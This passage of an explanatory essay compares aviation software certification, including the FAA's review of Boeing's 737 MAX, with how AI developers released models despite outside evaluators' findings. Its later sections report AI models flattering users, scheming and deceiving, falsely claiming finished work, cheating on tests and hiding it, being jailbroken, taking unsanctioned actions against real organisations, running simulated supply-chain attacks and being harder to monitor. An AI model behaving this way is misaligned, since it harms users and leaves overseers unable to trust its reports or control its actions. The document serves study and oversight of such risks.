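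The consultation closed 24 days before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, so the commenters could not have used the 737 MAX's missing alert as an example. Boeing had found that fault five months after approval, which is the situation GE described. Under GE's definition, the fault would have counted as an open problem report immediately. But this would probably not have led Boeing to warn the airlines, because the summary report goes to the companies affected by a problem in the design, and to the authority if it asks. The FAA's staff hadn't heard of the fault, so the agency could hardly have asked about it.

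## How authorities check the justifications

An authority can ask to see every open problem on an aircraft. But there may be hundreds, and a justification can depend on details of the code, another company's equipment or how pilots behave. Reviewers therefore rely mostly on samples, and in the United States many of the reviewers work for the manufacturer.

### The four software reviews

In 2003 the FAA described four reviews of a software project in its *Software Approval Guidelines*, an order for its own staff. Engineers call these reviews *stages of involvement*.

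| Review | When it takes place | What reviewers want to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Planning | The company has finished and checked most of its plans and standards | Would the company satisfy DO-178B if it followed these plans? |
| 2. Development | At least half of the requirements, design and code are ready | Is the company following its plans? |
| 3. Verification | At least half of the test and verification results are ready | Do the tests cover the requirements and the code? |
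| 4. Final | The company has built and verified the final version | Does this version satisfy every objective that applies to it? |

Reviewers can ask for problem reports from the second review onwards, so they can learn how a company classifies its faults long before approval. For the final review, the FAA listed seven kinds of document of special interest, including the problem reports and the Software Accomplishment Summary. It wanted companies to have "addressed" every software problem report before approval. A company can address a report by justifying the fault rather than fixing it.

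In 2011 the FAA added to the order a chapter on what its project engineers should do about open problems. Much of it matched EASA's draft of the same year, including the search for dangerous combinations of problems and the limit on their number. FAA engineers also had to make sure that the company had reviewed any open problems related to airworthiness directives, service bulletins or operating limitations. This check is useful because the company will struggle to argue that a fault is harmless if it has already led to a directive on another aircraft.

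The FAA preferred to hold reviews at the developer's site, where its staff could question the programmers and see the test equipment. It wanted the review team to include at least one person who knew software engineering and one who knew the aircraft's safety assessment. The team leader was to contact the developer at least six weeks ahead and suggest that it assess itself first. The advance notice gives the developer time to tidy its records, but it also means that the people who can explain them will be there.

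The FAA's involvement was normally low for Level D software. For Levels A to C, its staff could score a project on 25 criteria worth up to 212 points, and a lower score meant closer involvement. Companies earned points for experience, a good service record and a simple, familiar design. More than a quarter of the points depended on qualities such as the independence and workload of the FAA's *designees*, the people who make findings on its behalf. The FAA's own staff would therefore be less involved with an experienced manufacturer that had capable designees, although their involvement in a Level A project never fell below medium.

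In 2017 the FAA deleted this scoring chapter but kept the scoring worksheets in an appendix. It also deleted part of the chapter on reviews "to allow flexibility". Under the 2018 version of the order, FAA staff decide the scope and number of reviews, "if any", for each project, based on factors such as the software level and the applicant's experience. They can still delegate the reviews to designees.

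The 2018 order also dropped the chapter on problem reporting. The FAA explained that the topics of the deleted chapters were now covered in other documents or had been removed. Its 2022 circular has detailed rules for companies with open problems, but the only description of the FAA's own role is that the decision "may involve coordination with the certification authority". An engineer can presumably still reject a weak justification, since the FAA has to find that the applicant has shown compliance. But neither document contains the old instruction to review problems that a company wants to defer.

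### Examining one justification

In the hypothetical display example, an old altitude can stay on the screen after a pilot changes its source. The aircraft manufacturer lowered the problem's classification from Significant to Functional because a monitor in another computer blanks the old altitude within one second. Suppose an FAA engineer is reviewing the manufacturer's list of open problems.

The engineer can't read every entry closely. The FAA calls sampling the primary means of assessing compliance, and defines it as selecting a representative set of the development data. A representative sample helps her judge how carefully a company works in general, but it can easily miss a few bad justifications. If the manufacturer has 300 open problems in the lower classes and has misclassified six of them, a random sample of 30 has a 53 percent chance of missing all six. She will do better if she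 also picks entries where a mistake is more likely or would matter more. The altitude problem meets both criteria, because the manufacturer lowered its class and relies on another company's equipment.

She then traces the problem through the manufacturer's documents. The display is required to blank any altitude that is too old, and she can follow that requirement through the design and the code to the tests. This should confirm that the timer explains the fault, and may show why the tests missed it.

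She also traces the requirement to the safety assessment to see how the manufacturer graded a misleading altitude. If the grade is Hazardous, the claim that the remaining effect is Minor depends almost entirely on the monitor. A software specialist working alone could confirm everything about the timer and still miss this dependence, so the team needs someone who knows the safety assessment.

The summary report lists one trigger, a pilot changing the source, but the fault occurs because any change of source restarts the timer. If the display also switches automatically when a source fails, the fault can appear without any action by the pilot, just after the aircraft has lost one of its two sources. The engineer can check for automatic switching by finding every place in the code that restarts the timer. If she finds it, the companies need to repeat their tests with an automatic switch, because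 they have shown only that the monitor works after a manual change.

She should also check that the monitor in those tests ran the same software as the one on the aircraft. In a related procedure, the *conformity inspection*, FAA staff confirm before an official test that a company has loaded the approved version of its software.

The manufacturer's final entry doesn't depend on the crew. If it had relied on pilots to ignore the altitude for ten seconds after changing the source, the engineer would check that the approved flight manual included that instruction. The instruction wouldn't protect anyone if it appeared only in a problem report. A company can also intend to tell pilots about a fault and then fail to do so, as Boeing did with the disagree alert. The engineer would also want evidence that pilots could follow the instruction while busy with other tasks.

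The FAA has also questioned a claim that pilots could cope with a new design, rather than with an open problem. In May 2019, it reviewed Boeing's report on how crews would deal with the revised MCAS. In a letter to Elizabeth Pasztor, who led the Boeing unit that acts for the FAA, it asked for more evaluations by pilots, including three airline crews, and rejected Boeing's assessment that the effect on crew workload was a minor change. The letter is in the set of correspondence headed by Pasztor's *Re-Submittal of Deliverable 2, Certification Plan 23168* (2019). Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests in December 2019, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

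Another FAA comment shows a limit of this kind of review. The agency wrote that MCAS, considered on its own, did not meet the regulation's requirement to be "predictable and unambiguous". It recommended that Boeing clarify the analysis by treating MCAS as part of a wider trim function and explaining that pilots did not need to tell the two apart. That may well be a fair reading of how pilots use the system, but it changes the argument without changing the aircraft. Reviewers who make such a suggestion therefore need to check that the new argument is true as well as better written.

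The way a reviewer records a weak justification partly determines what happens to it. In the 2003 order, a *finding* meant that the company had failed to show compliance with an objective of DO-178B, while an *observation* was a possible improvement that the company did not have to make before approval. This distinction suits missing tests and incomplete plans better than it suits justifications, because the standard has no objective requiring that the remaining faults be acceptable. A reviewer could therefore think a justification weak but have no objective to cite against it. In that case, the engineer could still refuse the deferral.

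### What delegation leaves to the manufacturer

The FAA can authorise a company to make findings on its behalf under an *Organization Designation Authorization* (ODA). The members of Boeing's ODA unit are Boeing employees, who approve some documents themselves and recommend others to the FAA for approval. For example, in March 2019 Boeing sent the FAA its certification summary for new MAX flight-control software "for information only", along with forms approving it. The FAA had asked to see the summary for oversight.

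The FAA's reply form also has a box for delegating approval of a document to members of Boeing's unit, next to a statement that the FAA's own team "has not reviewed the document". A Boeing employee acting for the FAA could therefore approve a Boeing engineer's justification without anyone outside the company reading it.

Boeing sometimes wanted a quick answer on documents the FAA had kept for its own approval. On 27 February 2019, between the two MAX crashes, Boeing submitted a safety analysis of the stabiliser trim system and asked for a response by 4 March. On 4 March it submitted another, covering the flight-control system, autothrottle and yaw damper, and asked for a response by 6 March. Two days is very little time for someone outside the company to test the assumptions in a safety analysis. The FAA could take longer, but flight tests were due that same week.

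Several investigations found that this arrangement had worked badly on the original MAX. One was the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Fox Business' *FAA approved Boeing's 737 Max but failed to properly review it* quotes the panel's October 2019 conclusion that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel found Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some employees who held FAA authority.

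The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. This is more worrying than finding that someone broke the rules, because better compliance with the same process would not have prevented the misunderstanding. The Columbian reported that Boeing's engineers had done most of the work of showing that the aircraft complied and had not revealed critical details to the FAA. The inspector general made 14 recommendations on certification and delegation, and the FAA accepted them all, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

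Whistleblowers described similar problems to the Senate Commerce Committee. They said Boeing had ignored warnings from its own specialists on the 737 MAX and the 787, and that the FAA had sidelined senior engineers who raised concerns about the MAX. When the committee published its report, the FAA office that oversees Boeing was still investigating undue pressure on people working under the delegation programme.

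Delegation still has an advantage for open problems, because someone who has worked on the code is probably best placed to notice a missing trigger condition. But that person may also have colleagues waiting for the approval, and an outsider can't easily tell whether an insider agreed to leave a fault open because the argument was good or because the schedule was tight.

When the FAA reviewed the MAX again, it took back some of the work from Boeing's unit and made the compliance findings on the design changes itself, HSToday reported. It also kept the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft and planned to inspect each one in person.

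In January 2024, three years after the certification reform act, the FAA proposed rules, mandated by Congress, requiring applicants to submit certification plans with milestones. Applicants for large aeroplanes would also have to include safety-critical information in their plans and continue to disclose it afterwards. The MAX was approved partly because FAA engineers did not know enough about its design to question it, and these measures address that problem. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that in 2020 the inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers were unaware of a revision to MCAS, although the agency's flight test staff knew of it. Earlier disclosure would help engineers decide which open problems to examine, but they would still need the time and the specialists to examine them.

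### The audit of the 737 MAX software in 2019

In late 2019 the FAA and EASA audited the development of the corrected MAX software. Boeing was changing MCAS and redesigning the flight-control software so that each flight used both flight-control computers instead of one. The audit covered the specifications for using the second computer, according to HeraldNet.

Officials from both authorities met Boeing at a Collins site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on the first weekend of November. They did not approve the audit and asked for revisions to the documentation. Levin (2019) reported in *Audit of Boeing's 737 Max fixes could keep the plane grounded longer* that Boeing needed full audit results before the final simulator tests could take place.

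Reuters (Shepardson and Frost, 2019) reported different accounts of what was wrong from Boeing and a person briefed on the audit. Boeing said that the documents were complete and followed the format of its earlier submissions, but that the regulators wanted the information in a different form. The other person said that the paperwork was substandard and had gaps that prevented the regulators from finishing. EASA declined to specify the issues, so it isn't clear whether any of them concerned open problems. But its director, Patrick Ky, said that there was "still some work to be done", which suggests that the issues went beyond format.

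Even a dispute about documents matters for open problems, because a reviewer can't trace a fault as described above if the link between a requirement and its tests is missing. The reviewer then has to take the company's word for the fault's cause and effect.

Boeing repeatedly revised at least one major document that autumn, the plan for certifying the flight-control computer's software. It submitted versions on 25 October, 23 November, 4 December and 20 December, the last with a spreadsheet answering comments from the FAA and EASA. Pasztor's covering letter does not mention the November audit, so only the dates connect the revisions to it. Reviewers are supposed to examine this plan at the first of the four reviews, before the company does most of the work. Some late changes were reasonable because Boeing had changed the design during the year, but they meant that reviewers were still commenting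 on the plan while the company was preparing for flight tests.

Sources told Shepardson and Frost in November that the audit had not indicated any need to change the software itself. A person familiar with such audits said they often uncover inconsistencies or omissions in documents but rarely lead to software changes.

In January 2020, though, a software fault surfaced during another audit meeting with regulators, according to *New software issues could delay return of Boeing's 737 Max* (Kerley and Kaji, 2020). AirlineRatings' *Bouquets and brickbats for Boeing special committee report* describes what appears to be the same fault. When the aircraft's systems power up, a function checks that certain monitors are working, so that a failure does not go unnoticed. During a technical review, one of the monitors did not start correctly. Boeing said it was updating the software.

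A fault like this could undermine other justifications. If a company leaves a problem open because a monitor will catch it, the justification depends on the monitor running. The review found the fault towards the end of formal development, before Boeing had finalised the software.

The regulators later returned to Cedar Rapids to try to complete the audit, Reuters reported. The FAA's timeline lists an initial software audit, completed in the week of 15 June 2020, and a final one, completed on 14 September. The FAA says the audits were meant to verify that Boeing had correctly coded the safety requirements into the software. A separate advisory board, whose members had played no part in the original certification, also called for an audit of Boeing's development assurance process. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, delivered in November 2020, that audit took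 place and the board accepted Boeing's summary of the work. The FAA approved the design on 17 November, just over a year after the first meeting in Cedar Rapids.

### Whether the scrutiny works

The second MAX review shows that outside engineers can find weak documents, and probably real faults, when they have the time and authority to look. It doesn't show that they normally find them, because the aircraft had been grounded after two crashes, the FAA was making the compliance findings itself, and several authorities were checking the same design. During the original certification, with far less outside attention, the FAA missed the danger in MCAS.

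A better test would compare many aircraft, counting the open problems in each class at approval and checking whether aircraft with more of them had more software failures in service. Researchers would need the companies' lists, which are normally confidential, and the FAA's circular doesn't require anyone to publish them. Boeing marked the documents it sent to the FAA in 2019 as proprietary. In many of the covering letters, it also asked the FAA to return the data after use and didn't allow the agency to keep any of it. If companies usually set such terms, the FAA may not have a complete collection to study.

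The MAX's certification is one of the best documented, because so many people requested its records under freedom of information law. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists the documents the agency has released, including the software plan and the certification summary, but none is titled as a list of open problem reports.

Even with the lists, the comparison would be hard to interpret. A company that tests thoroughly and records every oddity may have more open problems than a careless one and still have safer software. Large programs will also have more problems than small ones. If reviewers do their job, they will have refused to let the most dangerous problems stay open, so the remaining ones could look harmless because the review worked.

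The authorities could answer a narrower question without publishing any company's data. For each software fault that led to an airworthiness directive, they could ask the manufacturer whether the fault was on its list of open problems at approval. If it was, they could read the justification and see which part was wrong, such as a missing trigger condition or a safeguard that did not work. If most of the faults were on no list, the justifications would matter less than the testing that failed to find the faults.

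## 2025 and 2026: AI models released with evaluators' findings unresolved

Lists of the open problems on an aircraft are normally confidential, but developers of *frontier models*, the most capable AI models, often publish some of the problems they knew about at release. They publish them in a *system card*, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Many cards include results from *external evaluators*, which are organisations outside the company that test its models. Three of the main ones are Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British government.

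In each case below, the developer decided for itself whether a finding was serious enough to delay a release. Most of the cases concern OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly because its recent cards describe outside tests in detail. A developer that published less would appear in fewer cases, regardless of how safe its models were. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that critics had faulted both Google and OpenAI for model cards that were late or missing.

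### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

The earliest case involves OpenAI's own testers. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI explained how this got through its review in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some in-house experts who had spent time with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no automated test for it. The company considered holding the update back because of the experts' impressions, but decided to launch it.

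It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and the process took about a day. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

The testers' comments were too vague to show what needed fixing, but they justified spending a few more days investigating. The user trial was weak evidence against the testers' concerns, because people often like being flattered and a sycophantic model can do well when a trial measures whether users like its answers. OpenAI had used similar evidence in training, through a new signal that rewarded answers users marked with a thumbs-up. It thought this signal had helped weaken the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspected that several changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem.

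OpenAI resolved the matter by restoring an earlier version. It also promised to treat behaviour such as deception and hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure the behaviour precisely.

A year later, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.5. In 29 percent of samples, the model lied about having completed an impossible programming task, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published the result in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and released the model on 23 April 2026.

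Some evidence suggests this was tolerable. The model wasn't deceptive on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, and Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming. OpenAI also ran the model on samples of its staff's coding work. It estimated that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4, but nearly all the incidents were low severity.

Still, a false report that work is finished is a serious fault in a model that people use for programming, because they may rely on the work without checking it. In its account of Apollo's tests, OpenAI doesn't explain why 29 percent was acceptable. Apollo also tested the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI gives no figure for the same task in its summary of those results, so readers can't tell whether the problem got better or worse.

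### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early *snapshot*, a version of the model saved during development. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests that Apollo advised against deploying it. Anthropic disclosed this advice in its *System Card* (2025), and Fortune reported it two days after the release.

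Anthropic replied that it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests of early snapshots. It thought the cause was that the model was too willing to follow harmful instructions in the *system prompt*, the text in which a developer or business customer tells a model how to behave. Anthropic had already worked on that problem and was confident that its changes also dealt with what Apollo had found, so it didn't seek a second formal assessment.

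Anthropic never released the version that Apollo had tested, so it didn't overrule Apollo's advice. But its conclusion that the final version was acceptable depended on two claims, that both companies had seen the same fault and that the changes had corrected it. The evidence for both came mainly from Anthropic. If some of the deception had a different cause, the changes and Anthropic's tests might both have missed it.

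Anthropic had hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. It lost much of that benefit when it relied on its own assessment to decide that Apollo's concerns no longer applied. A second test, this time of the final version, would have been better, even if it had only repeated the scenarios in which the snapshot did worst.

### Safeguards that AISI could get past

A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and a *universal* jailbreak works for many different requests. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test.

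OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it remained committed to working with AISI.

Testers in separate outside campaigns had found other jailbreaks, and the final safeguards blocked all the serious ones that OpenAI had verified. This is good evidence that OpenAI could fix such problems, but it doesn't establish that the company had fixed the one AISI found.

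A configuration problem is an ordinary mistake, but OpenAI doesn't explain why it didn't send AISI a corrected version and wait for the result. AISI had developed the jailbreak in six hours, so trying it again would probably have taken less than a day, though looking for new jailbreaks would have taken longer. OpenAI's next system card, published 11 weeks later, describes AISI's work on the new model's safeguards but doesn't mention a retest of GPT-5.5.

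That new model was GPT-5.6 Sol. This time OpenAI and AISI went through several rounds of testing and repair, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, states that OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks AISI reported, and that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI was more definite about the other tests, writing that it had mitigated every finding from four private testing companies before launch. It also reported that the success rate of the best attack found by its own automated testing fell from 10 percent to zero after further changes. It gave no comparable figure for AISI's jailbreaks and didn't say whether AISI had confirmed the fixes.

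To justify releasing the model, the company argued that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so the aim should be to make them take a lot of time and effort to find. It also argued that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of steps. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each step would make little progress, and other safeguards, such as account monitoring, might catch the attempt.

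AISI's results count against the most important part of this argument. Universal jailbreaks are dangerous because an attacker can reuse one at each step, and AISI's testers didn't find them slow or costly to develop. But those testers are experts, and OpenAI had given them information about the safeguards that a real attacker wouldn't have, so an attacker would probably need longer. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer.

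At release, OpenAI had dealt with particular jailbreaks but not the underlying weakness, and it said so openly. It promised more testing by AISI and continuous automated testing of its own. It had also made the safeguards stricter, so that they blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. These measures are sensible for a problem that nobody knows how to eliminate, but readers can't tell from them how much risk remained.

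### A measurement that cheating made unreliable

METR measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, and it usually reports the result as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

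METR couldn't get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated too often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task properly. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) published three estimates, each based on a different way of treating the tasks where the model cheated.

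| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure can make the model look less capable than it is, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

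METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI released the model to a group of "trusted partners" the same day, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. The wider release followed in July, and that month's system card summarises METR's report without adding a new measurement.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but METR's own test was supposed to provide a check that didn't rely on OpenAI's data or assume the new model would follow the trend, and it had failed to do so.

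OpenAI suggested that the cheating might reflect better instruction following and training that had made the model more persistent, so that it sometimes kept looking for ways to complete a task after it should have stopped. Persistence is a plausible explanation for the cheating, but a less convincing one for METR's observation that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. OpenAI's summary of METR's report omits that observation, although it links to the full report.

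AISI got somewhat different results in its cyber tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12 percent of samples, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.5. AISI and METR used different tasks, and METR warned that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. It is therefore hard to tell whether the new model cheated more in general or only in tests like METR's.

METR also disclosed limits on its independence. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR said that it had not changed its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

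### Actions outside the limits of a test

In one of AISI's tests before the wider release, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service while working on an impossible task, which set off a security alert at AISI. OpenAI mentioned this in the July system card as an example of attempted cheating.

A more serious report came on 4 August, less than four weeks after the card. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI had documented 19 actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* described sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

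AISI had given the models access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. It does this to find out what a model can do, so ordinary users would be less likely to see the same behaviour. AISI also bears some responsibility, since outsiders were at risk only because the test environment was connected to the internet. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained.

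The same kind of behaviour was an issue with OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. In a post about preparing the model for release, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to cover both the risk that someone would use Astra for an attack and the risk that Astra would take unauthorised action itself.

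OpenAI was fairly optimistic about the second danger. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect harmful cyber activity.

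The detailed report came 25 days after the release, but the problem was already public. Gooding, writing about the launch in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reported that independent tests had found Astra going outside its permitted scope.

OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right. A model might behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse in a cyber exercise that involves attacking something. The rates count completed attacks, so some of the difference may come from Astra's greater skill. GPT-5.6 Sol may have attempted attacks that it couldn't finish. Whether a model has become more willing or more able to attack makes little difference to a person whose software is the target.

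The missing classifiers matter more, because the released model has them, along with a system that monitors it for unauthorised actions and intervenes in severe cases. The 29.2 percent figure therefore indicates how often the safeguards would have to stop such an attack, not how often the released product would complete one. To find out whether the safeguards would stop these attacks, someone would have to repeat the simulations with all of them switched on, and AISI would be well placed to do so.

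OpenAI revised the system card several times in September. On 9 September, before AISI published its report, OpenAI added that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. That qualification is fair, but the card's list of changes, which runs to 29 September, has no entry responding to AISI's figures.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had said in June that it was reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI would then probably notice anything worse. It added that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra partly fits that description, since it was flagged less often and was harder to monitor. OpenAI pointed out that its evidence on monitoring came largely from tests in which it had told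 the model to evade the monitors. METR's concern was only a possibility, but it makes the lower number of flags weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would otherwise be.

OpenAI shelved the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in September 2026. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. AISI found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released and kept available. GPT-6.1 may have been worse, or OpenAI may have become more cautious after July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Either way, OpenAI was willing to withhold a model over this kind of problem when its own tests had found it.

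### The cases compared

| Model and release | Finding | Response and any retest | What remained open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's own testers thought its behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI launched it, then withdrew it within days | Nothing specific to this update, since OpenAI restored an earlier version |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo advised against deploying an early snapshot that often deceived | Anthropic changed the model and relied on its own tests; it sought no second formal assessment | Whether Apollo would have cleared the final version |
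| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Apollo found false claims of finished work in 29 percent of samples on one task | OpenAI published the result; it gave no figure for the same task for GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether later models do better |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI found a universal jailbreak for cyber requests | OpenAI changed the safeguards; AISI tried to check them but couldn't | Whether the changes worked against AISI's jailbreak |
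| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing | OpenAI worked on each one reported and promised more testing | Similar jailbreaks that AISI expected testers to find |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | METR could not measure a robust time horizon because of cheating | OpenAI suggested that greater persistence was the cause; its July card has no new measurement | The model's time horizon |
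| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI found unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, with cyber classifiers off | OpenAI released the model with classifiers and monitoring | How often the released version would do the same |

### What developers must disclose about outside findings

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. They must explain why they consider the risks acceptable, under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold, and whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to go ahead. They must also include any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. An agreement like METR's could therefore limit what the AI Office receives, and the public is entitled to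 a summary at most.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could meet the last requirement by naming the evaluators and describing their work, without listing each finding or saying how it responded. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. AISI's findings about cyberattacks might fall within that definition, but a finding that a model falsely claims to have finished a programming task probably would not.

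## Putting an AI evaluator's finding through the aviation procedure

Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples. OpenAI published the figure but didn't explain why it was acceptable. A supplier of safety-related aircraft equipment would have to give a fault like this its own entry in a summary report. Writing one for GPT-5.5 is a practical way to test how much of the aviation procedure works for an AI model.

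### One finding, field by field

The table has the fields that EASA and the FAA want for problems in the two highest classes, plus the technical cause, which a company has to determine when it assesses the problem. The entries use what OpenAI and the outside evaluators had published by late 2026, except that the last two entries are suggested wording and don't come from OpenAI.

| Field | Entry for GPT-5.5 | Complete? |
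| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | Any number OpenAI chooses | Yes |
| Affected item | GPT-5.5 (Apollo tested a near-final version) | Partly |
| Title | Model falsely reports that work is finished | Yes |
| Description | The model claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4 | Yes |
| Conditions | The task is impossible; other triggers unknown | Partly |
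| Class | Significant, provisionally | Partly |
| Related open problems | Attempts to cheat in 15 percent of samples in AISI's cyber tests | Partly |
| Technical cause | Not established | No |
| Mitigation or justification | Nearly all incidents in OpenAI's own coding work were low severity; no argument that 29 percent is acceptable | Partly |
| Functional limitations | Reports of finished work are unreliable, at least when the task is impossible | Yes |
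| Operational restrictions | Test the work independently before relying on it | Partly |

The four complete fields describe what Apollo saw. Most of the others concern whether OpenAI could justify leaving the problem open, and these are harder to fill in.

The affected item is the easiest of these to complete, since OpenAI knows how the version Apollo tested differs from the one it released. The conditions are much harder to specify. Apollo's task was impossible, but the model might also lie about difficult tasks, or when it runs out of time. An engineer could search the code of the hypothetical altitude display for everything that restarts the timer. An evaluator can't search a neural network that way and has to try one situation after another, so the list of triggers depends on which situations the evaluator thought of.

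To choose a class, OpenAI would need to know what its customers do with the model. A false report that a hobbyist's website is finished might waste an afternoon, but the same report about software that calculates drug doses could injure someone. EASA and the FAA tell suppliers who don't know how their product will be used to choose Significant. Applied strictly, that rule would put nearly every finding about a general-purpose model in the top class, because somebody can always use the model for something dangerous. The class would no longer help anyone find the worst problems.

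OpenAI could narrow the class by stating its assumptions, as an engine maker does in its installation manual. For example, it could assume that customers independently test any code that affects safety. A customer that does so might classify the problem as Functional. But an authority has to approve an engine's installation in an aircraft, whereas usually nobody outside a customer's company checks how the company uses an AI model.

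The field for related problems is useful here. A customer's automated tests could expose GPT-5.5 if it only lied about finishing its work, and its own honest report could expose it if it only cheated on the tests. A model that does both might pass the tests and report success, leaving the customer with no sign that anything is wrong. AISI and Apollo used different tasks, so their results don't show that the two faults occur together, but OpenAI could look for cases where they do.

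The cause is the field with the least information. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains that people can't interpret the numerical weights inside a deep neural network, so engineers can't fully trace its behaviour back to requirements. It also reports that EASA wants developers to document every step from the raw data to the finished model, partly so that engineers can look for the cause of an anomaly in those steps.

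This sometimes works for frontier models. OpenAI could compare the sycophantic GPT-4o update with the version before it, which led it to suspect that a new training signal had contributed. It could make the same kind of comparison here. GPT-5.5 made false claims about four times as often as GPT-5.4, so some change between the two probably explains the increase. OpenAI could test each suspected change by retraining smaller models without it, although that would cost far more than reading a few hundred lines of code.

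### When the test itself fails

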